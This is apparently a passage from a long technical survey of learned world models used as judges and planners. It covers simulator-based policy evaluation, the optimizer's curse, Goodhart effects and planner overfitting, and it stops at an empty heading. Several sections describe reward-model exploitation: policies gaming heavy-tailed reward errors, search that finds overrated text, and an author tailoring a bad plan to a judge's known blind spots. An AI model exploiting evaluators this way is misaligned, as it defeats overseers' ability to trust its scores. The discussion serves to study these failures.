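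The simulator also revealed dangerous behavior. When the instruction was to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, the generated video showed the gripper touching the hand. The team found the same behavior when they recreated the scene with props. However, each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and objects sometimes appeared in them from nowhere.

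Later systems handle longer episodes. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran eight policies in generated video for 30 seconds at a time, starting from the first images of trials in RoboArena, a program that compares policies on real robots. An AI system scored the 4,186 videos, and the results had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's leaderboard. The comparison took about 100 hours on a single high-end chip.

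*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six RoboArena policies, each tested on the same 90 sessions. The world model received the first image and the policy's full action sequence, so it judged fixed plans rather than policies that could react to what it generated. If those actions came from the real sessions, they could contain clues about what had happened, such as a second grasp attempt after the first failed.

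A model's predictions can correlate highly with actual success rates and still contain errors that matter to a judge. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two learned models on eight policies whose success rates in a conventional simulator ranged from 29.3 to 85.0 percent. The paper's own model ranked all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 percentage points on average. That is close to the smallest error the test could detect, since chance alone can shift a success rate by two or three points in 300 trials. The other model had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three best policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. It predicted success rates of about 67, 69 and 67 percent for them, when the simulator gave 79, 82 and 85 percent. A judge using those predictions with a pass mark of 75 percent would have rejected all three policies, and a judge looking for the best policy would have chosen a different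 one.

Other models overestimate how often robots succeed. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which also used a conventional simulator for comparison, the baseline models often showed robots completing tasks after failing to grasp the object. *DreamTrue* reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks easier than they were in reality, although it had only five real trials for each policy and task. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports scores slightly above the real ones, with strong correlations on all four tasks. Someone who knows the direction of the error can allow for it, but the direction evidently varies between models.

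The quality of the evaluations also varies. *BWM* (2026) lists correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 for six learned models that evaluated the same five policies. Ma and colleagues looked for the causes of such differences, using 324,000 segments of generated video that people had scored. Small errors built up over long rollouts until they could change the verdict, as the simulation lemma allows. Many general-purpose video models started well, but over 40 seconds the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. Attractive video did not guarantee a reliable evaluation either. A model that ignored the robot's actions and showed a motionless scene scored well on visual stability, though it was useless for evaluating policies.

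Ma and colleagues found that a larger model wasn't necessarily better. A general video model with 5 billion parameters scored slightly higher than one with 22 billion on measures the team had chosen because they correlated with good judging. The strongest existing model had been trained on robotics and driving videos. Jeon and colleagues got their results starting from a video model with only 1.3 billion parameters.

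These results show that a judge can rank policies well using a world model that played no part in making them. They leave open whether it could do so if it predicted less accurately than the policies it ranks. Most of the policies have no separate world model to compare with the judge's, and a video generator trained on a huge range of footage may well predict physical events better than anything inside the policy.

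The policies in these tests also tended to work in settings like those the simulators had learned from. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator's agreement with real trials depends on which policies researchers test. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations, just as MuZero's early models misjudged its later play. The safest response is to run a few real trials of each new kind of policy and compare the results with the simulator's predictions before relying on them.

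## What happens when plans are selected by an imperfect judge

A learned simulator can predict success rates well across a handful of robot policies and still badly overrate whichever policy scores highest out of thousands. A policy reaches the top partly because it is good and partly because the simulator's errors happened to raise its score. The highest score therefore tends to include a large upward error, even if the errors average zero across all the policies.

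### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose three plans all have a true value of zero, and a judge estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the judge picks the plan with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such errors averages 0.85. The judge therefore overestimates the chosen plan by 0.85 on average.

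The disappointment shrinks when the plans differ in true value, because the best plan then often scores highest without being overestimated. If the three true values are one unit apart, the judge picks the best plan 73 percent of the time and overestimates the chosen plan by 0.54 on average. If they are three units apart, the judge picks the best plan 98 percent of the time and the average overestimate is 0.07. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives these figures, which replace original ones that were too small because of a simulation error.

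Most judges choose among more than three plans, whose quality varies. Suppose the true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent error that also follows a bell curve around zero. The correlation r between scores and true values then measures how good the judge is, from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfection. The average true value of the top-scoring plan follows in three steps:

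1. Divide every score by the standard deviation of the scores. The result, z, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Among plans with a given z, the average true value is r × z. The rest of the true value is independent of the score, so choosing by score can't select for it.
3. The winner has the largest z. Write m(n) for the average of the largest of n independent draws from the standard bell curve. The winner's true value then averages

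r × m(n)

If r is 0.5, the errors have three times the variance of the true values, so the scores have a standard deviation of 2. With 100 plans, m(n) is about 2.51. The winning score averages 2 × 2.51, or about 5.0, but the winning plan's true value averages only 0.5 × 2.51, or about 1.25.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which combines each score with prior knowledge about plans of that kind. In this example, the adjustment multiplies every score by r², or one quarter, which turns 5.0 into 1.25 and removes the disappointment. The same plan ranks first because every score shrinks by the same fraction.

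The adjustment can change which plan the judge chooses when some scores are more reliable than others. A plan that scores 3 with the errors above has an adjusted value of 0.75. A more familiar plan might score only 1.2, but its error might have a standard deviation of just 0.5. Its adjusted value would then be four-fifths of its score, or 0.96, so the judge should prefer the familiar plan.

A second judge can also score the winning plan. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, they did not affect which plan won, so its score averages 1.25 instead of 5.0.

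### More plans or a better judge

The table shows how the averages change as the judge compares more plans.

| Plans compared | Winning score, r = 0.5 | Winner's true value, r = 0.5 | Winner's true value, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 7.70 | 1.93 | 3.85 |

The first ten plans help more than the next ninety. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that m(n) is never more than √(2 ln n), which grows very slowly. It also notes that no method of selecting among n such plans can do better on average than a perfect judge.

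Going from 100 plans to 10,000 raises the winner's average true value from 1.25 to 1.93. Keeping 100 plans and raising r from 0.5 to about 0.77 has the same effect. One way to raise r is to average the scores of several judges. If five judges each have a correlation of 0.5 and their errors are independent, their average score has a correlation of 0.79. With all five scoring the same 100 plans, the winner's average true value is 1.98, slightly better than with 10,000 plans scored by one judge, and this takes only 500 scores. Averaging would help much less if the judges shared the same errors, for example because all five had read the same misleading manual.

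This formula multiplies the effect of search by the effect of prediction, so selection gains nothing if there is only one plan or if the judge has r = 0. Once there are a few dozen candidates, improving the judge usually helps more than adding plans. A judge with r = 0.5 would need about two million plans to match a perfect judge choosing among 100.

The formula also counts against the claim that a judge has to predict as well as the plan's author. The benefit declines in proportion to r, with no sudden drop when the judge becomes less accurate than the author. A judge with r = 0.5 gets half the benefit that a perfect judge would get from the same plans.

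### When more selection stops helping

The formula assumes that the judge's errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for good and bad plans. If either assumption fails, comparing more plans can be useless or harmful. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends on the judge's accuracy at the very top of the ranking. When a judge picks the best of 64 candidates, the winner's score has a nearly even chance of being in the top 1 percent for all possible candidates. A judge could be wrong about that 1 percent and still do well on any measure of average accuracy.

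They prove what happens as the number of candidates grows, provided that true values have an upper and a lower limit and that errors are independent of them:

- If errors follow a bell curve, the winner's true value keeps rising toward the best possible.
- If errors follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, it rises to a plateau.
- If errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous ones are not very rare, it eventually falls back to the average of a plan picked at random.

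A very high score could come from an excellent plan with a large favorable error or from an ordinary plan with a slightly larger one. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 6 is about 245 times rarer than an error of 5, so the excellent plan is much more likely. If they follow a Laplace distribution, each extra unit makes an error rarer by the same factor, so beyond a certain point higher scores add no further evidence that the plan is excellent. If the distribution has heavy tails, an error of 101 may be almost as common as one of 100, so a very high score provides almost no evidence of the plan's quality.

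Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had found a similar contrast for true values with no upper limit. Suppose a judge accepts only plans above some score and keeps raising the bar. The average true value of the accepted plans can rise without limit if the judge's errors are sufficiently light-tailed, but it falls back to the average for all plans if the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have a much lighter tail. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They show that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies.

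These results leave open what happens if the error in a plan's score is related to the plan's quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, report that such a relationship doesn't change the nature of the effect when both true values and errors are light-tailed. But Gui and colleagues conclude that if the worst plans have the most variable scores, selection can end up worse than picking at random, even with bell-curve errors. In one of their simulations where selection eventually backfired, the judge still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

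Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze the same danger for answers that are either right or wrong. The highest of n scores from a bell curve is roughly its mean plus its standard deviation times the square root of 2 × ln n. If right answers have a higher mean, by d, but wrong answers have a larger standard deviation, by s, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one when n is roughly

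exp(d² / 2s²)

The same reasoning applies to a company choosing between sound and reckless business plans. Suppose forecasts for sound plans have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and forecasts for reckless plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The crossover comes at about 260 plans of each kind. If half the plans are sound and half are reckless, choosing the plan with the highest of ten forecasts is more likely to yield a sound plan than choosing at random. The highest of a million forecasts belongs to a reckless plan about 85 percent of the time, and that share keeps rising as the company considers more plans.

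How often real judges fail in this way depends on the task. Kwa and colleagues tested two *reward models*, neural networks that score a language model's answers in place of human raters, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as average. All six exceptions were on a set of programming problems. One of those six reward models was most accurate when choosing between two programs, and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. Three others, when choosing among 32, did 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than picking a program at random.

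One suggested safeguard is to have the judge rank a sample of answers whose quality is known, and to limit the number of candidates if the top-ranked answers are bad. This raised accuracy by about 9 points on average on the six problem cases, but a sample of 32 answers can't show what would happen with thousands.

### An author who knows the judge's weaknesses

In the formula, plans get large favorable errors by chance, but someone who knows how the judge goes wrong can produce such a plan deliberately. Suppose one plan in a million has a feature that makes the judge overrate it by ten points. Only about one in 10,000 sets of a hundred random plans would include such a plan, and the feature is so rare that it has almost no effect on r. But someone who knows about the feature can build it into the first plan, so limiting the number of plans doesn't protect against it.

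A search that uses a judge's scores as feedback can find the judge's weaknesses even if the plan's author doesn't understand the judge or mean any harm. Kwa and colleagues used a reward model's gradients to search for high-scoring text, and the best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The language model they used for comparison would produce that text about once in 10^582 attempts, so ordinary sampling would never have found it. The score wasn't extreme, which is mildly encouraging about that reward model, but a better search might find text that scores higher.

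A correlation describes average performance on plans that nobody has tailored to the judge, so it guarantees nothing about plans that have been. The margin for error in the previous section also covers tailored plans, because it relies on a limit B that holds for every plan the judge might evaluate. Such limits are much harder to establish than a correlation.

The claim that a judge has to match the author is therefore stronger when the author is trying to get a bad plan approved. Even then, the author mainly needs a good model of the judge rather than of the world. For example, a mediocre engineer can get a bad design approved if they know that the safety inspector never opens a certain cabinet.

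### How far ahead a planner should trust its model

A reinforcement-learning planner with a learned model searches for the plan that the model scores highest, so it favors plans whose scores are too high because the model is wrong. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this planner overfitting. Suppose a fluke in the cart's training data leads its model to predict that releasing the brake and then applying it fully stops the cart instantly. Few plans depend on that prediction, but the highest-scoring plan may well be one of them. Chua and colleagues warn that even a small bias in a model can significantly affect the controller that uses it.

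A model's average accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a planner will do when it searches with that model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of a world model called LeWorldModel, compared three trained versions on a navigation task. The version with the worst one-step predictions was by far the best at planning toward distant goals. It succeeded in 23 trials where one of the more accurate versions failed, and the reverse happened in two. One tentative explanation is that the more accurate versions led the planner toward extreme actions. But the versions also differed in how much past information they used, so comparing three of them isn't enough to settle the cause.

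A planner can limit the damage by looking less far ahead. The simulation lemma from the previous section shows roughly why. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, each reward is between 0 and 1, and the model's error on each step is at most e. A planner that considers only the first H steps can lose up to 100 − H by ignoring later rewards. It can lose up to another e × H(H − 1) because of the model's errors, which is twice the lemma's limit. The total is at most

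100 − H + e × H(H − 1)

which is smallest when H is about 1/(2e). With an error of 0.02 per step, the best horizon is about 25 steps. With 0.01, it is about 50, and with 0.005 or less the planner should look all the way to the end. These are worst-case limits, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern, in which doubling the error halves the horizon.

Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis established this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). They controlled the horizon with the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. A planner with a poor model may earn more reward by planning with γ = 0.9, even if the true objective uses 0.99.

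Their explanation is that a long horizon makes overfitting easier. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is best whatever the model predicts. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible model, so chance patterns in the data can mislead the planner in more ways. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that in their experiments an intermediate horizon worked best, and that the best horizon lengthened as the model improved. *POMRL* (2022) shows the same pattern with models estimated from 5, 10, 20 or 50 samples per task. More samples reduced the loss from planning and lengthened the best horizon.

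Recent systems still face this trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon of a cross-entropy planner while keeping its learned model fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 8.8 to 85.8 percent worse than at the usual six steps, and planning took at least three times as long. Replanning from a real observation at every step didn't remove the problem.

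The best horizon can also vary within a task. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a system to estimate how much the model's errors accumulate around each situation, so that it could look further ahead where the model was reliable. It learned more efficiently than the methods they compared it with.

### Ensembles and familiar actions

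Another remedy is to have the planner detect when its model's predictions are unreliable. Chua and colleagues' five networks make this possible because their predictions differ where there is little data. To score a plan, the planner makes many copies of the current situation, assigns each copy to one network, and uses that network to simulate the plan. It then averages the rewards over the copies.

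Suppose the five networks score one plan 90, 20, 15, 25 and 20, and another 40, 42, 38, 41 and 39. A planner that used only the first network would choose the first plan, but one that averaged all five would choose the second, because the averages are 34 and 40. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, the method matched the final performance of two leading methods that used no world model, with one-eighth as much experience as one and one-125th as much as the other.

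Averaging reduces the influence of a single network's mistake but doesn't penalize disagreement among the networks. A more cautious judge could use the lowest of the five scores, or subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes this kind of pessimism for choosing among a language model's answers.

Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal an error that all its members share. If all the cart's training data was recorded before its brakes wore out, all five networks will predict roughly the same braking distance, and it will be too short. A pessimistic planner also tends to reject unfamiliar plans that would have worked, much like the judges who reject whatever they can't follow.

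A planner can also stay close to actions it has data about, as MuZero does when its policy network steers the search. Developers training language models often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the original. They measure the distance with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities the two policies give to each action. Kwa and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate.

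Kwa and colleagues also prove that the penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a policy can behave normally 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise produce an answer that the reward model wrongly scores at a million. This adds about 1,000 to its average score without making its answers better. With heavy enough tails, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score this way while the penalty stays close to zero. They point out that capping the reward prevents this.

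Choosing the best of n answers is less exposed to the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that it avoids the severe form of the failure for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones. The distance from the original policy grows only as the logarithm of n, so extreme scores stay rare. Limiting n therefore helps keep the chosen answers close to those the original policy is likely to give.

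### Language models as authors and judges

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how good a judge has to be before extra search pays off. One language model wrote database queries or short programs to solve school mathematics problems, and a judge, which they call a discriminator, scored them. They compared three methods:

- *Re-ranking* generates several complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score.
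- *Iterative correction* asks the author to revise the best answer, for up to ten rounds.
- *Tree search* builds an answer one step at a time, scoring possible completions and continuing from the most promising partial answer.

The first experiment simulated judges of different quality. Each judge looked up the right answer, then gave the correct score with a fixed probability and the reversed score otherwise. Re-ranking improved steadily as that probability rose. Tree search did worse than the other methods at 80 percent or below, but improved sharply and began to beat them at 90 percent. Iterative correction usually showed no clear advantage over re-ranking until the judge was perfect.

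They then used language models as judges. The table shows the percentage of correct queries on Spider, one of two sets of database questions, when the judge was a model they had trained for the task. Without a judge, the query-generating model's most likely query was correct 62.3 percent of the time.

| Method | Trained judge | Trained judge with the query's results | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
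| Re-ranking | 61.5 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Iterative correction | 51.7 | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| Tree search | 56.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |

With the weakest judge, all three methods did worse than using no judge. The judge could tell a correct query from a wrong one 69.7 percent of the time, which rose to 88.5 percent when it was given the result of running each query. This improvement made re-ranking worthwhile. The more elaborate methods helped significantly only with a perfect judge, and tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the others.

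Revision gave the author more chances to produce something the judge overrated. On Spider, re-ranking correctly answered 37 questions that iterative correction got wrong. In 15 of them, the author had found the correct query, but the judge scored a later, wrong one higher. On the mathematics problems, one author turned its programs into plain-English explanations, though nobody had designed it to fool the judge. The judge scored these explanations highly because they shared words with the question, but they wouldn't run, and accuracy fell to 10.2 percent, compared with 39.7 percent for re-ranking.

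The models in these experiments date from 2023, and the 90 percent threshold is specific to this setup. But *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a 2026 survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, also finds that the value of search depends on the judge. Search works best in mathematics and programming, where a numerical check or a set of tests can reliably confirm an answer. Studies in these fields routinely report gains of 10 to 40 percent over taking a model's single most likely answer. The survey describes search as fragile when the judge's scores are noisy, for example in questions about retrieved documents, where a judge can confirm only part of the answer.

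Gui and colleagues found that some reward models gave their highest scores to programs that were worse than average. Those models estimated a program's quality without running it. A judge that runs good tests doesn't have to predict what the program will do in the cases those tests cover, so it can select from many more candidates before its errors determine which one it picks.

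## Experiments that give the planner a perfect model

To test whether a planner is limited by its learned world model, researchers can replace that model with the true one, usually a simulator, and leave the search and the objective unchanged. If the planner does much better, errors in the learned model were holding it back. If it does about as well as before, something else is limiting it.

### What replacing the model can show

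A small gain from a perfect model has several possible explanations. The learned model may already be good enough for the task. The search may miss the good plans with either model. Or the objective may score the wrong plan highest even when every prediction is correct.

The cart with worn brakes can fail in this last way. It rolls at 1 meter per second toward a dock 54 centimeters away, and full braking slows it by 1 meter per second every second. Suppose its world model has the exact braking rate, but the planner looks only two steps ahead and scores each plan by how close the cart gets to the dock without touching it. Coasting for two steps leaves 14 centimeters and full braking leaves 22, so the planner coasts. After one step, the cart is 34 centimeters from the dock and needs 50 to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it will hit the dock at about 0.57 meters per second.

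Ten brake settings over two steps make only 100 plans, so the planner can try them all. A longer planning horizon or a score that took the cart's speed into account would have prevented the crash, but a better model or a more thorough search would not have.

Replacing the learned model with a perfect one can also give misleading results. A simulator may supply information that no learned model could have, and engineers may have tuned the rest of the planner to suit one of the two models. A weak model and weak search can each limit the benefit of improving the other, as in the earlier example of a planner that gained a little from a perfect model, a little from more search, and a great deal from both. The experiment also measures only how much the finished planner's remaining model errors hurt its performance, not how much data and effort it took to make them that small.

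### Simulated robots with learned and true dynamics

An early comparison supports the view that prediction is the hard part. *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and colleagues, 2019) used 18 simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a humanoid, to test methods that learn a world model. Each method had 200,000 steps of experience. Their performance leveled off well below what they achieved with the true dynamics, and also below that of methods that learn to act without a world model. Wang and colleagues called this plateau the dynamics bottleneck.

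*Planning with Exploration* (2020) attributes the bottleneck to a loop in which a flawed learned model can lead the planner to a mediocre policy. Acting on that policy produces data about mediocre behavior, which does little to correct the model. If this is right, the true model helps so much partly because the planner no longer has to collect good data.

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, trained their models on fixed recordings, so the planner did not influence the training data. They used a separate policy, saved at five stages of its training, to record 500 episodes that ranged from random movement to skilled behavior. They then ran the same cross-entropy planner with the learned models and with the simulator.

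On four of the five systems, the planner earned only slightly less reward with the learned models than with the simulator. The tasks were to swing up a pole on a cart, spin an object with a finger, catch a ball in a cup, and walk on two legs. The true difference may be even smaller, because the team tuned the planner's settings on the simulator and kept them for the learned models. Together with the 2019 results, this suggests that much of the earlier gap came from poor data, though the two studies used different methods.

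On the fifth system, a humanoid that had to stand, every learned model failed. The planner found a series of actions that, according to the model, would let the humanoid float in midair. With the ball and cup, the model predicted collisions correctly in ordinary rollouts, but the planner found actions for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through the cup. Predicted reward rarely exceeded actual reward when the planner used the simulator, but it often did with learned models, and with the humanoid it did at almost every step.

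These are examples of planner overfitting. Lutter and colleagues also found that average prediction error was a poor guide to a model's usefulness. The ball-and-cup planner earned a high reward only with a model that predicted in coarse time steps, even though its error was ten times that of models with finer steps. The model has to predict that the ball can't pass through the cup, but it doesn't have to predict exactly where the ball goes after bouncing off.

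*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already described this problem, in which training improves a model's fit to the data without making the planner better at its task. It proposed weighting some of the training data more heavily as a first remedy. The "objective" in its title is what the model is trained to achieve, whereas this section is about the rule the planner uses to score outcomes.

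### MuZero with a simulator

MuZero is a game-playing program that searches inside a learned model. It allows a more detailed test because researchers can change its search and its model separately. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studied MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small board.

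Searching before each action raised a trained MuZero's performance by 7.4 percentage points over using no search. Searching in the simulator instead of the learned model raised it by a median of only about 2 more points. The largest gain was in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the score more than doubled with 625 simulations per move. But the simulator included information that isn't visible on the screen, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible, so this gain probably overstates the value of better prediction.

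These figures leave out what happened during training, so they may understate how much search and prediction matter. A version that looked only one step ahead throughout training reached a median of 46.7 percent of the full program's performance. A version that used deeper search during training, but none afterward, reached 90.3 percent. The program's networks had already absorbed most of the benefit of search by the time the team tested it. A better model might also have helped more during training than it did afterward.

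Hamrick and colleagues then replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one level before looking further ahead, without guidance from the policy network. Performance fell sharply, even when the search used the simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once and choose the one leading to the highest value. Choosing actions this way did substantially worse than following the policy network with no search.

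Since the simulator always produced the right next position, the problem was the value function. It was least accurate for positions reached by moves the program rarely made, and breadth-first search explores those moves as readily as any others. He et al. found that MuZero's search broke down without its policy network, which fits this explanation.

The value function's errors also limited how much the simulator helped in new situations. The team trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified *Pac-Man* game, then tested them on mazes of a different kind. Searching in the simulator helped, especially for programs trained on few mazes, but performance leveled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Performance began to fall after 125 simulations with the learned model. It held up longer with the simulator, but had begun to fall by 3,125 simulations.

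### Targets beyond the planning horizon

A planner without a value function needs another way to score the state where its rollout ends. Robots often use the distance from that state to a target, such as a picture of the finished task. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested how well this works on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object.

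The planner uses MPC with the cross-entropy method. It searches 5 steps ahead for the actions whose predicted results come closest to the target. The targets came from 5 or 20 steps later in an expert's demonstration of the same task.

With the simulator as its world model, the planner succeeded in 92 percent of trials when the target was 5 steps ahead and in 41 percent when it was 20 steps ahead. Every prediction was exact in both cases, but a five-step rollout could not reach the farther target, so the planner had to judge partial progress by distance. Distance can be misleading because a robot arm may have to move its gripper away from the target position to get a proper hold on an object. Even without a detour, good and bad plans can end up about equally far from a distant target.

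The learned model succeeded in 76 percent of trials with the near target and 40 percent with the far one. Replacing it with the simulator raised success by 16 percentage points for the near target and 1 point for the far one. Whether prediction looks like a serious obstacle therefore depends on which target is tested.

The results for the two models aren't entirely comparable, though, because the simulator's planner measured distance using the true positions of the gripper and the object, while the learned model's planner compared numerical summaries of images. The fall from 92 to 41 percent is more reliable evidence, because the model, search and distance measure stayed the same.

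Other changes to the planner also suggest that the objective is the problem. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters made better predictions, but it didn't extend the distance at which a five-step planner could reliably distinguish an expert's actions from random ones. On three tasks where the planner always failed, using ten times as many candidate plans produced no successes in 60 trials.

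Looking further ahead did help. The table gives success rates on eight of the tasks, with targets 20 steps ahead. A 20-step rollout takes four times as many predictions as a 5-step one, so the researchers tested it with both a quarter as many candidate plans and the full number.

| Rollout and search | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, 100 candidates | 16.9% | 3.8% |
| 20 steps, 25 candidates | 29.4% | 46.3% |
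| 20 steps, 100 candidates | 36.9% | 55.0% |

With the short rollout, the simulator did worse than the learned model, presumably because the planners measured distance differently. It did clearly better once the rollout was long enough to reach the target. The difference in distance measures may also explain part of that advantage, but the results suggest that better predictions help more when the planner has a score that can make use of them.

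Looking only a few steps ahead limits the damage from errors in the model, but it makes the planner's decision depend more on how it scores the last state it predicts. If that score is a poor measure of progress, the planner needs a model that stays accurate all the way to the goal.

Giving the planner nearby targets avoids this dilemma. With only a picture of the finished job, a planner looking five steps ahead succeeded in 30 percent of trials. Using the same amount of computation to look 30 steps ahead raised this to 47 percent. Looking five steps ahead with intermediate targets five steps apart raised it to 76 percent. But those targets came from an expert who had already done the job, and Alrasheed and colleagues describe finding them without an expert as an open problem.

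### Changing only the objective

Researchers can also replace the objective while keeping the world model and the search. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) does this with LeWorldModel, the learned world model whose less accurate versions led to better plans for distant goals. An agent has to reach a point in a flat space that a wall with a door divides into two rooms. The model turns each image of the space into 192 numbers. The planner looks 25 steps ahead and chooses the actions whose predicted result has numbers closest to those of the goal image.

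The model's predictions were accurate enough for the planner to look much further ahead. Even after 75 steps, their error was only 19 percent of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. But the distance between the sets of numbers for two points was a bad measure of the distance between the points themselves. It rose with real distance up to about 80 units, then leveled off, and fell slightly beyond about 120. The planner could therefore improve its score by moving away from a distant goal. In 26 of the 37 failed trials with distant goals, the agent finished further from the goal than it started.

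Singh tried two replacements without retraining the model. One used a simple formula to recover the agent's position from the 192 numbers and measured distance in the space itself. The other was a small network trained to estimate how many steps apart two images were. The table shows the percentage of goals 100 steps away that the agent reached, both with Singh's own version of the model and with the one LeWorldModel's developers released.

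| Planner's score | Singh's version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between image summaries | 26 | 14 |
| Distance between recovered positions | 88 | 70 |
| Estimated number of steps | 98 | 34 |

The step estimate did best on Singh's version, although it measured spatial distance less accurately than the recovered positions did. It partly accounted for the wall, since for pairs of points equally far apart, its estimates were 24 percent higher when the wall lay between them. A planner needs an estimate of how long it will take to reach the goal, and two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close together even though the path between them is long.

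The step estimate did much worse on the released version, whose predictions were less accurate. As a result, the small network was evaluating predicted situations that didn't resemble the real ones it had trained on. These errors affected the simpler position formula less. How well an objective works can therefore depend on the model that supplies the predictions.

These effects are large, but they come from one independent researcher using one toy environment, 50 trials per condition, and one training run for each version of the model. Singh also claims that the more accurately a version predicted one step ahead, the less often it succeeded with distant goals. The paper's figures don't quite support this, because the released version predicted less accurately than Singh's and also planned worse.

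The remedy may not work on harder tasks either. Alrasheed and colleagues found that learned scores did no better than the simple measure of distance on their robot tasks. The evidence that a bad objective can make a planner fail even with a good model is therefore stronger than the evidence that a better objective is easy to find.

### Using a world model to choose among proposals

A world model can also evaluate plans generated by a separate policy. Alrasheed and colleagues used π0, a robot policy that turns images and written instructions into movements, to generate eight action sequences at every step. Their world model predicted the result of each sequence, and the robot carried out the first part of the sequence whose predicted result was closest to a target five steps ahead. The success rate across the 16 tasks rose from 65 to 77 percent.

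In this arrangement the world model evaluates proposals, and replacing it with the simulator shows how much a perfect predictor would add. On the seven tasks where π0 had room to improve, the learned model achieved 82 percent of the simulator's gain, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. An untrained model with the same targets and proposals did worse than π0 alone, so the model needed some ability to predict, though not a perfect one.

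The targets again came from expert demonstrations, which greatly helped the judge with the objective. The judge's success also depended on the quality of the proposals. On tasks with new objects or movements, π0 succeeded 2.5 percent of the time alone and 6.2 percent with the judge.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2025) used video generators in a similar way. An AI system that can interpret images proposed several plans, a video generator predicted what the robot would see if it followed each one, and the system used those predictions to choose a plan. The best generator raised success at identifying partly hidden objects from 50.3 to 64.8 percent. When a robot arm had to handle objects, the best result with a generator was 46.5 percent, compared with 44.5 percent without one, a difference of four successes in 200 trials.

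Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second gain was small because contact between objects is hard to predict. This is plausible, but they compared video generators with one another and with no model, but not with the simulator, so it is unclear how much success would have risen with better predictions. Another of their results suggests that prediction wasn't the only limit, because the same generator helped much more when a weaker robot policy proposed the actions. It raised that policy's success on the same tasks from 24.0 to 44.7 percent.

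More search helped in the object-identification task. With one generator, raising the average number of predictions per trial from 3 to 11 increased success from 53.4 to 61.0 percent. Success also depended more on how accurately the generated video followed the robot's actions than on how good it looked. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about recent work in general.

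### Language-model agents with tools

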